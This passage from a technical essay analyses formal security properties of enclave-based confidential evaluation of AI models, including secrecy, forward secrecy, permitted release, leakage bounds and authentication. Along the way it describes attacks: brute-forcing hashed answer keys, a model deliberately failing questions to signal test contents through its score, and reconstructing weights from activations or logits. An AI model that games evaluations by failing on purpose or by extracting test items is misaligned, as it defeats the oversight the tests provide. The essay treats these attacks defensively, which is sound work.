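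Pairs cause a similar problem because, as Blanchet and colleagues point out, an attacker who knows only one half can't derive the whole pair. If D stores the model as two files, `<M1, M2>`, the attacker can learn M1 without violating a claim that the pair is secret, so D should mark each file as secret. The model's architecture isn't part of M either. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues left it fully visible to the outside researcher and list hiding it as future work.

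### Keys stolen after the run

An attacker who can't decrypt D's message today can store it and wait for a key to leak. *Forward secrecy* means that the secrets of a finished run stay secret even if the attacker later obtains the parties' long-term keys. In the example protocol, the long-term keys are ak, kD and kE.

The Tamarin claim above already includes forward secrecy. The condition `#r < #u` makes an exception only for thefts of ak that happen before D sends M, and thefts of kD and kE have no exception. In ProVerif, the modeller divides time into phases:

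```
( ... the protocol ... ) | ( phase 1; out(c, (ak, kD, kE)) )
```

The protocol runs in phase 0. When phase 1 starts, the protocol's processes stop, and the attacker receives the long-term keys and still has everything it recorded earlier. `query attacker(M)` must hold in both phases.

Blanchet and colleagues apply this to two keys in their client-server handshake. If the server's signature key leaks in phase 1, the attacker can impersonate the server from then on but can't read old sessions. If the client's decryption key leaks, the attacker can read all old sessions. Blanchet and colleagues note that this model leaves out sessions still running when the key leaks. The Tamarin claim includes those sessions, because a theft can happen at any point in a run.

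In the example protocol, k is the only key that decrypts M, so forward secrecy depends on the enclave deleting k, which it does by shutting down after step 5. If the enclave used one permanent decryption key for all runs, a single theft of that key would expose every model it had tested to anyone who had kept the traffic. Schnabl and colleagues avoid this by using fresh keys.

A symbolic verifier treats deleted data as still present unless the formal model represents the deletion explicitly. In Tamarin, the rule that lets the attacker steal k can require a fact `Running(k)`, which the enclave's last step removes, so k can't be stolen after that step.

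*Refining Authenticated Key Agreement with Strong Adversaries* (Lallemand, Sprenger and Basin, 2025) proves forward secrecy for a similar kind of protocol, in which one party sends the other a key. The proofs are written by people and checked by a program called Isabelle. They start from an abstract model of secrecy and refine it in stages until it contains real messages and an attacker who can compromise keys.

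E can make the same claim for T, with an event `SendsItems(T, y)` in place of `SendsWeights(M, y)`. D needs forward secrecy for as long as the weights are valuable, and E needs it for as long as the test is in use.

### Why the test items need more

In the symbolic model, M and T are both fresh names, which the attacker cannot guess. This assumption is realistic for the weights but not always for a test. The items may come from a pool of questions that D also has, and the answer key may be only a few letters long.

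Suppose the test has ten questions with four choices each, so there are 4^10 = 1,048,576 possible answer keys. To fix the key in advance, E publishes its plain hash, `h(A)`, where A is the string of ten letters. Nobody can invert the hash, but anyone can hash every possible key and find the one that matches. This takes about a second on an ordinary computer. D can then train the next model to recite the answers.

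A longer key doesn't necessarily help, as a few more cases show. The times assume a billion hashes a second, which a single graphics card can exceed.

| What E hashes | Candidates | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| Key to 10 four-choice questions | 1,048,576 | a thousandth of a second |
| Key to 20 four-choice questions | about 1.1 trillion | 18 minutes |
| Key to 50 four-choice questions, when D has answers to all 50 and at most 5 are wrong | 534,053,356 | half a second |
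| One question from a public pool of 10,000 | 10,000 | no time at all |
| Five questions from that pool, in order, hashed together | about 10^20 | about 3,000 years |

A test with 50 questions has about 10^30 possible answer keys, far too many to try. But a developer who has seen the questions can have its own model answer them, and then only needs to search the keys that differ from the model's answers in a few places.

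The last two rows show that hashing items one by one is much worse than hashing them together. E may still want to hash them separately, for example to reveal a single question later. Even the 3,000-year figure is for one machine, and a developer with several thousand machines would need less than a year.

The attacker has to know the format of the items to enumerate candidates, and the format is rarely secret. In the pilot that Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe, each side gave the other a mock version of its asset, with invented contents but the same attributes and interface, so that people could write the evaluation code without seeing the real asset. D can learn what to enumerate from a mock test with four choices per question.

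The commitment in the example protocol, `h(<T, rT>)`, stops this attack. If rT is a random 256-bit number, the attacker has to guess it along with T, so even an attacker with only two candidates for T can't find out which is right. rT has to stay secret. Websites store a random value, called a salt, next to each hashed password to slow down attackers who want to crack many passwords at once. A salt stored this way wouldn't protect E's answer key, because an attacker who can read it can include it in every guess.

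Schnabl and colleagues describe plain hashes of the model and of the audit code and data, which their enclave publishes in a log. This is harmless in their prototype because the benchmarks are public. If the test were a few hundred unpublished questions, nobody could guess the whole set from the hash, but anyone who had obtained a copy could confirm that it was the real test. If the data were a short answer key and the code were known, someone could find the answers by guessing keys until the hash matched. Nobody could recover M from a plain hash of the weights, but the hash does show whether two evaluations used the same model, which D may not want people to see.

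### Offline guessing and strong secrecy

A verifier that checks only derivability misses the attack on the answer key. In this ProVerif script the enclave and everything else have been left out except the hash:

```
free c: channel.
fun h(bitstring): bitstring.
free A: bitstring [private].
query attacker(A).
weaksecret A.
process out(c, h(A))
```

The claim `query attacker(A)` is true, because no function gets A out of `h(A)`. The claim `weaksecret A` is false. It expresses resistance to *offline guessing*, which means that the attacker can't check a guess without further contact with the protocol. Formally, if P is the protocol, this is an equivalence between two versions of the world:

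```
P | phase 1; out(c, A)     ≈     P | phase 1; new A2: bitstring; out(c, A2)
```

The attacker first watches P or takes part in it. In phase 1, P is over and the attacker receives either the true A or an unrelated random value, and has to find out which. With the plain hash, the attacker can easily do this by hashing the value they received and comparing the result with the hash from P. If the process is `new r: bitstring; out(c, h((A, r)))` instead, the attacker can't tell which value they received, and both claims are true.

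Guessing through the protocol is much harder than guessing offline because each guess takes a run that E has to join, and E can stop after a few runs.

Resistance to offline guessing still treats the secret as an unknown random value. *Strong secrecy* is the equivalence claim for an attacker who knows two tests, T0 and T1, and wants to find out which one E is using. In the words of Blanchet and colleagues, the secret's value "should not affect the observable behavior of the protocol." If P{T0/T} is the protocol with T0 in place of T, the definition is

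P{T0/T} ≈ P{T1/T}

for all T0 and T1 that the attacker can construct.

Strong secrecy and resistance to offline guessing can differ when a party treats particular values specially. Suppose that, as a sensible precaution against contamination, H first compares the test items with a public list of questions known to be in many training sets, and stops with an error if it finds a match. The claim `weaksecret T` can still hold, because T is a fresh name in the formal model and never matches anything on a public list. Strong secrecy fails, because the attacker can choose a T0 that is on the list and a T1 that isn't, and use the error message to tell them apart.

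The forms in the two tools are as follows:

| Claim about T | ProVerif | Tamarin |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker never derives T | `query attacker(T).` | `not (Ex #j. K(T) @j)` |
| The attacker can't check a guess of T offline | `weaksecret T.` | after the last step, output `diff(T, ~t)` with `~t` fresh |
| The attacker can't tell T0 from T1 | `noninterf T.`, or `choice[T0, T1]` in place of T | `diff(T0, T1)` in place of T |

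Tamarin has no phases, so to model offline guessing, the modeller has to add a rule that no protocol step follows the guess. In ProVerif, `noninterf T` lets T take any value the attacker can build, while `noninterf T among (T0, T1)` limits T to the listed values. According to the manual, `noninterf` is trivially true if T is a name created inside the process with `new` or doesn't occur in the process. In either case ProVerif has nothing to replace, so the two versions it compares are identical and the proof doesn't show that T is secret.

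For the example protocol, both equivalence claims fail if the formal model includes the result R. A corrupt D knows M and H, so D can compute eval(M, H, T0) and compare it with R. Whether this is acceptable depends on what D and E agreed to release. The analysis below omits R and covers only whether the other messages keep T secret.

### When the weaker claim is enough

Proving that the attacker never derives a secret is usually easier than proving an equivalence, so it would be useful to know when strong secrecy comes for free. Cortier, Rusinowitch and Zălinescu (2007), in *Relating two standard notions of secrecy*, answer this for protocols built from pairs, signatures, and symmetric and public-key encryption. For an attacker who only listens, they prove that derivability secrecy and strong secrecy are equivalent if the messages satisfy three conditions. They give a counterexample for each:

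- Every encryption uses its own random number. If someone encrypts the secret s and a public value n with the same key and the same random number, the two ciphertexts are equal exactly when s = n.
- The secret is not part of a key. If s is the key to a message that contains something recognizable, the attacker can try candidates for s until the decrypted text makes sense.
- The messages don't contain operations that take things apart, such as `fst(s)`. An attacker who sees `fst(s)` may not be able to derive s but can tell some values of s from others.

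Signatures need one more assumption, given by the equation for `getmess`, that anyone can read a signed message from its signature. Many real schemes instead produce short signatures that E would send separately from the message. Suppose E publishes only such a signature on the answer key. Without the equation, the attacker can't derive the answer key but can test each guess by checking it against the signature with E's public key, so the signature is as dangerous as a plain hash. With the equation, a verifier reports that the attacker can read the answer key, which exaggerates the leak but still gives a warning.

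The conditions are stricter for an active attacker, who can also send messages. The main new condition is that honest parties don't test the secret. Cortier and colleagues give the example of a party that decrypts an incoming message, compares the contents with a public value a, and replies "ok" if they match. An attacker who forwards the ciphertext of s to this party can't read s, but can tell from the reply whether s = a.

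Such tests can be hard to spot. In a protocol modelled on Otway-Rees, a classic key exchange, the server is supposed to check only a participant's name. But an attacker can deliver a ciphertext from one session in another, which puts the secret where the server expects the name. The paper therefore gives an automatable procedure that overestimates the places a secret can reach. The Yahalom protocol, another classic, passes this check, so if its session key is underivable, it is strongly secret for any number of sessions.

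The example protocol for confidential evaluation doesn't meet these conditions. First, it uses a hash, which isn't among the functions the theorem covers, and the plain hash of an answer key is a counterexample to any simple extension of the theorem to hashes. Second, in step 5 the enclave compares the hash of `<T, rT>` with cT, which is a test involving the secret. Third, the theorem for active attackers requires encryption keys that are fixed in the protocol's description, but E encrypts with whatever key arrives in the evidence. This third problem affects almost any protocol of this kind, since nobody knows the enclave's key before the enclave exists.

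The protocol might still have strong secrecy for T, but someone has to prove it directly, which can be difficult. Cheval, Cortier and colleagues (2026), in *Simultaneously Proving Privacy and Verifiability*, write that voting protocols, whose privacy claims are also equivalences, are still at the limit of what tools such as ProVerif and Tamarin can handle. Nobody can guess M, however, so derivability secrecy is usually all D needs, provided that D makes the claim for every part and version of the model.

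### If D already knows half the items

If T consists of ten items and D has already seen five of them, perhaps because E took them from an old public exam, the claim that D never derives the whole of T is still true, but it would also be true if D knew nine. The stronger claim that D never derives any item is false before the protocol starts. The useful claim is that D never derives any of the five items it hasn't seen.

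Offline guessing has the same problem. If the claim is about T as a whole, D can always tell T from a random value by looking at the items it recognizes, so the modeller must again limit the claim to the unknown part. Knowing the other items doesn't help D against a commitment, but against a plain hash of the answer key it reduces the number of keys D needs to try from over a million to 4^5 = 1,024.

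Strong secrecy needs no adjustment. Its definition already assumes that the attacker knows everything about T0 and T1, so the two tests can share the five known items and differ in the rest. Unlike the other claims, strong secrecy also prevents D from learning through the protocol whether a question D already knows is on E's test. If T0 contains a certain old exam question and T1 doesn't, D can't tell which test is in use. Strong secrecy doesn't make the score on known items more meaningful, because the model may have trained on them.

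### If E uses the same items on a rival's model

E will want to reuse a good test, so suppose E runs T on D's model and later on a rival's. Derivability secrecy then has to hold over both runs, and E's exceptions for stolen keys have to cover both, as with the weights.

A modeller can easily miss this case by having E's process create T with `new` at the start of each run. Every run then has its own test, and the verifier never checks an attack that combines two runs. The modeller has to declare T once, outside the part that repeats. The model should also put both D and the rival developer under the attacker's control, because either may pass what it learned to the other.

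Resistance to offline guessing also holds across many runs if E's commitments include random numbers. But if E gives two models the same test and reuses rT, cT is identical in both runs, and everyone can see that the models took the same test.

Strong secrecy as defined above doesn't hide whether E used the same test in two runs. It compares a world where both runs use T0 with one where both use T1, and in each world the two runs' commitments match. Proving that the reuse is hidden requires a different equivalence, with T0 in the first run and `choice[T0, T1]` in the second. That equivalence fails if E reuses rT, because the commitments are then equal in one world and different in the other. E can remove that difference by choosing a new random rT for each run.

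It isn't obvious that E should want this. A reader comparing the two models' scores wants to know that the tests were the same, and identical commitments are a simple way to show it. But a rival who sees D's old commitment in its own start evidence learns that D may have useful information to sell. E could use new random numbers for each commitment and have the enclave confirm, only after both runs, that the two contain the same test.

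One common definition of secrecy, often required for keys, is that the attacker can't tell the secret from a fresh random value in each session. This definition fits tests poorly because a test is meant to be reused across sessions. Blanchet and colleagues show a handshake that fails the requirement because the attacker can replay a message and make several sessions use the same key, which is a real defect for keys.

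### If message lengths give away the size

Encryption hides the contents of a message but not its length. A model with 70 billion parameters at two bytes each takes up 140 gigabytes, and its encrypted form is nearly the same size. The host can therefore estimate the number of parameters, which many developers don't publish. The length of E's message similarly reveals the approximate length of the test.

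Revealing the size of M doesn't violate derivability secrecy, because M can't be derived from its size alone. But leaking sizes makes offline guessing easier in practice. If D suspects that T is one of twenty known benchmarks of different sizes, the length of the ciphertext may identify T even without a hash to check guesses against. Strong secrecy fails for two tests of different lengths, because the lengths of their ciphertexts distinguish them.

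A symbolic verifier reports none of this because its terms have no length. Its attacker cannot distinguish `aenc(T0, r, pk(k))` from `aenc(T1, r, pk(k))`, even if T1 is a hundred times longer. The verifier does account for the number of messages. If E sends the items one at a time, a ten-item test produces ten messages and a twenty-item test produces twenty, so the equivalence fails, as it should.

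Cryptographers don't usually require encryption to hide a message's length. Schnabl and colleagues require encryption that is "IND-CCA secure", a standard definition in which the attacker tries to tell apart the encryptions of two messages of the same length. E's claim can likewise be that nobody can tell T0 from T1 if they are equally long. To check this in ProVerif, the modeller adds a function `len`, has each party publish `len(x)` along with the encryption of x, and states `equation len(T0) = len(T1)`. Without the equation, the proof fails, as it should, because tests of different lengths can be told apart.

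The practical remedy is padding, which means adding meaningless data until the message reaches a standard size. This adds little data for a test, which E can pad to, say, 100 megabytes. But padding 140 gigabytes of weights to 500 gigabytes more than triples the upload, and the time the model takes to answer may reveal its size anyway. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues expect a related leak once evaluations run on clusters of GPUs, where the timing of messages between the chips could reveal proprietary details of the system. Neither ProVerif nor Tamarin would find that leak in a formal model like this one, because the formal model does not represent time.

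## What the published result is allowed to reveal

Strong secrecy of T fails once D sees the result, because D can run M on both candidate tests and compare the scores with R. A better protocol wouldn't help. Suppose strong secrecy of the weights held against an evaluator who knows T and sees R. Then R would have to be the same whichever model D sent:

eval(M0, H, T) = eval(M1, H, T)

for every pair of models M0 and M1. A test on which every model gets the same score measures nothing. The argument also works with the roles exchanged. If D sees R and still can't tell any two tests apart, then D's model gets the same score on every test. So every useful evaluation violates strong secrecy of both M and T.

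Many ordinary programs have the same problem. *Declassification*, Sabelfeld and Sands's survey of definitions for the deliberate release of secrets, mentions the password check, which reveals when a guess is wrong, and a program that publishes the average of secret salaries. The standard definition, noninterference, rejects both programs because it doesn't let public output depend on secrets at all.

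D and E need secrecy except for a *permitted release*, which is the information about M and T that both accept the result will reveal. A loosely worded exception can allow more to be revealed than it appears to. In an example from the same survey, a shop may record four digits of a customer's card number, but the rule doesn't fix which four, so an attacker who asks for different digits at each purchase has all sixteen after four purchases.

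### The ideal referee

One way to state the goal is to imagine a referee whom both parties trust completely. D gives the referee M and E gives the referee T. The referee runs H, announces R and forgets the rest. The idea comes from cryptography. *Auditor in a box*, a 2026 post on using an enclave as a neutral auditor, traces it to Andrew Yao's 1982 "Millionaires' Problem", in which two people want to learn who is richer without revealing their wealth.

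A protocol meets the goal if an attacker gains no more from it than from the referee. Cryptographers make this exact with a *simulator*, an algorithm that interacts only with the referee and must imitate everything the attacker would see in the real protocol. If nobody can distinguish the imitation from the real messages, those messages reveal nothing about M beyond R, because R was the only information about M that the simulator had.

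In *Formal Abstractions for Attested Execution Secure Processors*, Pass, Shi and Tramèr found that an enclave is similar to such a referee but not equivalent. In their model, the owner of the hardware can install any program and run it on inputs as often as they like. The hardware signs each output together with the program that produced it. The program's memory persists between runs, and the owner can't read it. Pass and colleagues prove that if only one of two parties has such hardware, no protocol can match the referee in general. They use a strict definition that requires security even when arbitrary other protocols run at the same time.

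The trouble comes from the attestation key, which all protocols share. A signed output stays convincing outside the run that produced it, so an attacker can use it to prove to a stranger that somebody took part. The ideal referee leaves no such proof. But an evaluation result is usually meant to convince strangers, so it makes sense to imagine a referee who hands out R with a certificate, though D may not want the certificate if the score is bad. Pass and colleagues show that one server with an enclave can serve any number of clients that have no enclave, provided that everyone trusts a public string set up in advance.

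The ideal referee is also fair, meaning that either both parties get R or neither does. Pass and colleagues prove that a single enclave can't guarantee this for functions in general, even if it has a trusted clock. Since the host can drop E's copy of R, the goal has to use a slightly weaker referee, who shows R to a dishonest party first and lets that party decide whether the other gets it.

### Two versions with the same result

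The other way to state the goal changes strong secrecy as little as possible. The attacker must still be unable to tell two versions of the protocol apart, but only if both versions give the same result. For an outsider who sees R and all the network traffic:

if eval(M0, H, T0) = eval(M1, H, T1), then P{M0/M, T0/T} ≈ P{M1/M, T1/T}

If the attacker is E, both versions contain the same test, and the claim must hold for every test E might submit. If the attacker is D, both versions contain the same model.

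For example, suppose the test has three questions and R is the number answered correctly. One model misses only question 1 and another misses only question 3. Both score 2, so E must not be able to tell them apart. If the enclave also reveals which question the model missed, the claim fails. If D and E had instead agreed to release the mark for each question, the two models would have different results and the claim wouldn't apply to them.

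Sabelfeld and Sands discuss this form under the name *delimited release*. The program may reveal only the values of expressions that the programmer lists. Here the list has one entry, `eval(M, H, T)`.

The two statements of the goal usually agree, but not if R identifies the secret without revealing it. Suppose R includes a plain hash of the weights, like the one that the enclave publishes in the design by Schnabl and colleagues. Two models with the same R then have the same hash, so they are the same model. This leaves no pair of different models to which the two-version claim applies, so the claim would be true even if the enclave also published the weights. Sabelfeld and Sands make the same point with a program that is allowed to release the hash of a password and then releases the password itself.

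The referee version doesn't have this gap, because a simulator that receives only `h(M)` can't produce M. Long results cause the same problem as hashes, because hardly any two models would give exactly the same answers to a thousand open-ended questions. If E will see the answers, D should insist on the referee version. The two-version claim is adequate for a short result such as a score, though a symbolic verifier may not be able to express the condition about equal results.

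### Three correct runs that leak

In each of the next three cases, the protocol works as designed. The evidence is genuine, the commitments open correctly, and only `eval(M, H, T)` leaves the enclave.

Suppose E writes a harness that outputs the model's weights as its "score", so eval(M, H, T) = M. E then has a copy of the weights, but the protocol still does no worse than the ideal referee, which would also run this harness and give E the weights. The two-version claim is also true, because two models now give equal results only if they are equal. The claim that the attacker never derives M can be proved too, as long as the formal model gives `eval` no equations.

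D would notice such a harness when reading the code, but E can hide data more subtly, such as in the digits of a 64-bit decimal score that nobody looks at. Safeguards inside the enclave don't necessarily help. Schnabl and colleagues run the audit code in a sandbox so that it can't tamper with the rest of the enclave, and Trask and colleagues prevent hidden code from calling functions that could send data out, but in both designs the scoring code still sets the value of R.

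D can train a model to copy each question into its answer, so if D receives the answers, D learns the test questions. The obvious remedy is to give the answers only to E, who already knows the questions. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes this arrangement in the August 2026 pilot, where the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), one of the evaluators, was the only party to decrypt and grade the answers from its run.

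But if D sees even the score, the model can signal through it. D can build a model that fails every remaining question after it recognises a particular one, then infer from a terrible score that the question is on the test. A commenter on *Auditor in a box* describes a similar trick, in which an untrusted model that inspects a company's private data raises a false alarm if the company uses a certain training technique. If the harness clears the model's memory between questions, the model can spoil only its answer to the recognised question. One spoiled answer hardly changes the total, but D can spot it much more easily in a list of marks for each question.

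Losing a good score may deter D somewhat from failing deliberately, but not much if D can first submit a throwaway model to learn about the test and then submit the real one.

R can reveal too much even when nobody is malicious, for example when an evaluation exports activations, the intermediate numbers that a model computes between question and answer. Auditors want activations because some failures don't show in the answers. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) describes work by Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, using enclaves from Tinfoil, which published the article. Pour Demain's design lets an auditor record activations and compute input gradients, which measure how much a small change to each input would change the output. It also includes controls on what leaves the enclave. The method works on models as large as GLM-5.1, which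 has about 744 billion parameters and took about a third longer to run in confidential mode.

McCann-Sayles and Verma write that the weights never leave the enclave and that the auditor gets only the results of an agreed computation. Both statements can be true even if those results are enough to reconstruct some of the weights. Much of a language model's computation is multiplying a list of numbers x by a matrix of weights W to get y = Wx. If W has 4,096 columns, then 4,096 independent inputs and their outputs determine it. With the inputs as the columns of a matrix X and the outputs as the columns of Y, W = YX⁻¹, apart from rounding errors. A model processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token supplies one such input. An auditor who records the numbers just before and just after this multiplication could therefore reconstruct W from a few thousand words of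 text.

Recording activations only between whole layers makes the weights harder to reconstruct, because each layer combines several multiplications with other operations. Gradients can reveal weights more directly. For example, the gradient of a single weighted sum with respect to its inputs is the list of weights.

A more cautious design would analyze the activations inside the enclave and release only a conclusion, such as the number of prompts on which a deception detector fired. This works for an auditor who already has a detector, but it is less useful to one who wants to explore the model before knowing what to look for. I expect much of the disagreement between developers and auditors to be about such cases.

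### Leakage in bits

In all three cases, the result can carry more information than its purpose requires, so D and E should agree on a limit. A result with N possible values carries at most log₂ N bits.

| What leaves the enclave | Possible values | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail on the whole test | 2 | 1 |
| Number correct out of 1,000 | 1,001 | about 10 |
| One 64-bit number | 2^64 | 64 |
| Pass or fail on each of 1,000 items | 2^1,000 | 1,000 |
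| 1,000 answers of 500 tokens each, from a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens | 128,000^500,000 | about 8.5 million |

Eight billion 16-bit weights contain 128 billion bits. The number of correct answers can reveal at most a tiny fraction of those bits, whatever the harness does. But exported activations can contain as many bits as the weights. If a model of this size has 32 layers, and each passes on 4,096 16-bit numbers per token, its activations total about 2.1 million bits per token, so they reach 128 billion bits after about 61,000 tokens.

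To connect these counts with an attacker's chances, Smith, in *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow*, starts from the probability of guessing a secret in one try. Let X be the secret. Before the run, the best guess is the likeliest value, and after the run it is the likeliest value given R:

V(X) = max over x of P[X = x]

V(X | R) = sum over r of (max over x of P[X = x and R = r])

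leakage = log₂ V(X | R) − log₂ V(X)

A leak of one bit doubles the attacker's chance of guessing the secret, and a leak of ten bits multiplies it by 1,024. Smith proves that if the program is deterministic and all secrets are equally likely, the leakage is exactly log₂ of the number of possible results.

For example, a test of ten four-choice questions has 4^10 possible answer keys, so V(X), D's initial chance of guessing the key, is about one in a million. If D learns only how many of its model's answers were right, R has 11 possible values. The leakage is then log₂ 11, or about 3.5 bits, and D's chance of guessing the key rises to about 1 in 95,000. If D learns which answers were right, R has 2^10 possible values, the leakage is 10 bits, and the chance rises to 1 in 1,024.

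The number of possible results also limits the leakage in every other case. Each term in the sum for V(X | R) is at most V(X), so the leakage can't exceed log₂ of the number of terms, even if the harness uses randomness or some secrets are more likely than others. This makes the limit useful against a malicious harness or model. *Auditor in a box* proposes a simple output filter that lets through a single bit per run, which bounds the leak no matter what happens inside. The count of possible results has to include error messages and refusals, because a party can signal with those too.

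Older definitions of leakage use Shannon entropy, which measures average uncertainty, and Smith shows how this can mislead. In one example, a program prints an entire 80-bit secret if the secret's last three bits are zero and otherwise prints "1". The Shannon measure gives a leak of about 10.2 bits, although the attacker learns the whole secret one time in eight. A program that always prints the last 11 bits leaks 11 bits by the same measure, but the attacker then has only a 1 in 2^69 chance of guessing the whole secret. Smith's measure gives about 77 bits for the first program and 11 for the second.

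The number of bits leaked doesn't measure how much a leak matters. Twenty bits of a model's weights are worthless, but an entire answer key can be that short. Even one bit may be valuable to a competitor if it reveals whether D uses a particular training method.

### Repeated runs

If one run can give N different results, n runs can give up to N^n combinations, so they reveal at most n log₂ N bits. This is reassuring for the weights, because extracting 128 billion bits from the number of correct answers on 1,000 items would take about 12.8 billion runs, or about 400 years at one run per second.

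The situation is much worse for a test. Suppose E releases the mark for each question on a four-choice test. D can learn the full answer key, however long the test is, by submitting one model that always answers A, one that always answers B and one that always answers C. If all three get a question wrong, its answer is the fourth choice. If E releases only the number correct, D needs at least six runs to be sure of finding the key to a ten-question test, because five runs have only 11^5 = 161,051 possible outcomes and there are 4^10 = 1,048,576 possible keys. A simple method needs at most 21 runs. D first submits a model that always answers A, then changes one answer at a time and notes whether the score goes up, goes down or stays the same.

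The sum of the limits is only an upper bound, and how close an attacker gets to it depends on the questions they can ask. Smith compares two programs that each leak one bit per run. Repeated password checks reveal the secret slowly, because each wrong guess rules out only one password. A program that reports whether the secret is larger than a chosen number lets the attacker halve the possibilities every time. In the millionaires' problem, one millionaire could learn the other's fortune to the dollar, if it is under a billion dollars, by repeating the comparison 30 times with invented figures.

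The permitted release should therefore limit the total revealed over the life of the secret as well as the amount revealed per run. Pass and colleagues describe a hospital database in an enclave that answers statistical queries until a privacy budget runs out and then refuses. This works only if the enclave remembers earlier queries and the host can't reset the count by restoring an old copy of the enclave's memory. Schnabl and colleagues include this attack in their threat model. The enclave in the example protocol doesn't outlive its run, so D and E have to keep count themselves, and E should count the runs of all developers together.

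Even a permitted release can help someone copy a model. In its final step, a language model multiplies a list of, say, 4,096 numbers by a matrix to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. These lists of scores all lie in a space of 4,096 dimensions, although each may have over 100,000 entries. Anyone who collects slightly more than 4,096 complete lists can find the model's internal width and recover the final matrix up to a change of coordinates. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used this to attack commercial models in 2024. In 2025, Schnabl and colleagues acknowledged that their own design still didn't prevent ordinary users from copying the audited model through prompts. A harness that releases only the number correct doesn't supply the scores that Carlini's attack needs. If D agrees to release those scores, whatever E can infer from them is permitted by definition.

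### Writing down the permitted release

Sabelfeld and Sands sort rules about release by what comes out, who controls it, where in the system it comes out, and when. For a test with 1,000 items, D and E might agree on the following:

| | Agreed rule |
|---|---|
| What | D gets the number correct. E also gets pass or fail for each item. |
| Who | D and E must both approve H, and neither can change it alone. |
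| Where | Only the result message may depend on M or T. All errors produce the same fixed message. |
| When | The enclave releases R after the last item. E joins at most three runs with T, counting all developers. |

Under this agreement, the enclave must encrypt the two results separately. D's goal is that E and the host learn no more about M than they would from a referee who gave E those 1,000 marks in each run. E's goal is that all developers together learn no more about T than they would from a referee's three scores, which carry at most 30 bits in total.

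Neither goal protects a party from an unlucky choice of R or guarantees what Sabelfeld and Sands call robust declassification, the property that an attacker who takes part learns no more than one who only watches. E chooses the questions and D chooses the model, so each can influence what the result reveals about the other's secret, within the agreed limits.

The limits also apply only to what the enclave releases. In the 2026 pilot, according to MINT Research, AVERI gave Google a confidential report with qualitative findings and some small-scale figures, and nobody published a score. A written report can reveal much more about a test than a score does, but AVERI wrote this one and was also the party with a test to protect.

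## Agreement between developer, evaluator and enclave

Even if nobody learns M or T, E can end up with a score from another run, another test or another company's model. To prevent this, E needs *agreement*, which means that when E accepts a result, the enclave has taken part in the same run with the same data. *A Hierarchy of Authentication Specifications* (Lowe, 1997) sorts the guarantees a protocol can give into four levels, each stronger than the one before.

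### Four levels of agreement

Lowe's definitions name both parties, but the events of the example protocol omit the names because the settings in H already fix the keys of D and E. If H were instead a general program that served any evaluator, the events would need an extra argument e for the evaluator's identity. E would record `EvalAccepts(e, s, R)` with its own identity, and the enclave would record `EnclaveRuns(e, s, R)` with the identity of the evaluator it was set up to serve in that run. The enclave would not need a name, because only enclaves running H would record `EnclaveRuns`.

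Leaving out the exceptions for stolen keys, all four claims begin in the same way:

```
All e s R #i. EvalAccepts(e, s, R) @i ==> ...

aliveness:
    Ex e2 s2 R2 #j. EnclaveRuns(e2, s2, R2) @j
weak agreement:
    Ex s2 R2 #j. EnclaveRuns(e, s2, R2) @j
non-injective agreement:
    Ex #j. EnclaveRuns(e, s, R) @j
injective agreement:
    Ex #j. EnclaveRuns(e, s, R) @j
      & not (Ex e2 #i2. EvalAccepts(e2, s, R) @i2 & not (#i2 = #i))
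```

*Aliveness* means only that some enclave running H has completed a run for somebody. Suppose the result evidence is just `sign(<result, m, R>, ak)`. Another evaluator, F, tests a model and gets a score of 71 percent. The host passes F's evidence to E, who accepts it. Aliveness holds because an enclave did run, but weak agreement fails because no enclave ever ran for E.

Adding e to the signed message gives *weak agreement*. Suppose E tests one model in January and another in March, and in March the host delivers January's evidence again. Weak agreement still holds because an enclave has run for E, but that enclave never ran with March's data, so non-injective agreement fails and E attributes the old model's score to the new one.

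Adding cM and cT gives *non-injective agreement* on m, cM, cT and R. If E tests the same model twice on the same items to see how much the score varies, the host can still cheat by blocking the second run and delivering the first result again. E then accepts two results from one run of the enclave and concludes that the score does not vary.

*Injective agreement* rules this out. The full result evidence contains nE, which E never uses twice, so E can't accept the same s twice. Based on reasoning by hand, the example protocol achieves injective agreement. According to Tamarin Prover's manual, the agreed data must always include a fresh value such as nE.

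A protocol can fail to guarantee even aliveness. *Symbolic verification of cryptographic protocols using Tamarin* (Basin, 2018) gives a small example in which two parties, A and B, share a key and each has to decrypt the other's challenge. An attacker can send A's challenge back to A in a second session, where A decrypts it, and then use the answer to complete the first session without B taking part.

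The formulas don't require the enclave's event to come before E's, although Lowe's definitions do. *Extending the Authentication Hierarchy with One-Way Agreement* (Wilson, Asplund and Johansson, 2023) proves that requiring this order makes no difference. Suppose E accepted a result before the enclave had computed it. The attacker could then block every later message, so the enclave would never compute the result. That run would violate the formula even without the ordering requirement.

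### Synchronisation

An attacker who can predict a message can deliver it before its sender sends it. Agreement doesn't exclude this, so Cremers, Mauw and de Vink (2006), in *Injective Synchronisation*, define a stronger property. Take any message that should come before E's acceptance at time i, and let p be the time at which its sender sends it and q the time at which its recipient receives it. Both properties require the contents to match. They differ in the order of events:

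- agreement: p < i and q < i
- synchronisation: p < q < i

*Injective synchronisation* also requires each acceptance to have its own run of every partner.

For example, suppose D and E number their runs instead of choosing random nonces. They publish their commitments in January and plan to start run 18 in March. The host can start an enclave in January with 18 in place of both nonces, and keep the start evidence until March. D and E's checks then pass, so they send M and T and accept the result. Injective agreement holds because all three have the same data and nobody reuses the number 18, but synchronisation fails because the enclave received the numbers two months before D and E sent them. This gives the host two months to extract k, which random nonces would have prevented.

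Cremers and colleagues acknowledge that attackers cannot always exploit a failure of synchronisation, and they report that most protocols in a public library that satisfy injective agreement also satisfy injective synchronisation. But synchronisation makes replay easier to exclude. They prove that a synchronising protocol is also injective if every other party involved must act in a chain of messages that starts with E and returns to E before E accepts. The example protocol has such a chain, in which E sends a nonce to the enclave, the start evidence carries it to D, D sends the weights to the enclave, and the result returns to E. A modeller can check for this chain by reading the protocol, whereas tools that count matching events need time that grows exponentially with the length of the run.

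The definition of synchronisation applies only when all of a party's partners are uncompromised. If D is dishonest, synchronisation gives E no guarantee, so E can't rely on it alone.

### When the enclave can't identify its client

Many enclaves can't identify their clients. Wilson and colleagues point out that designers keep the component that signs evidence as simple as possible, and that it may have no information about who requested it. Web connections are usually similar, because the browser checks the website's certificate but has none of its own.

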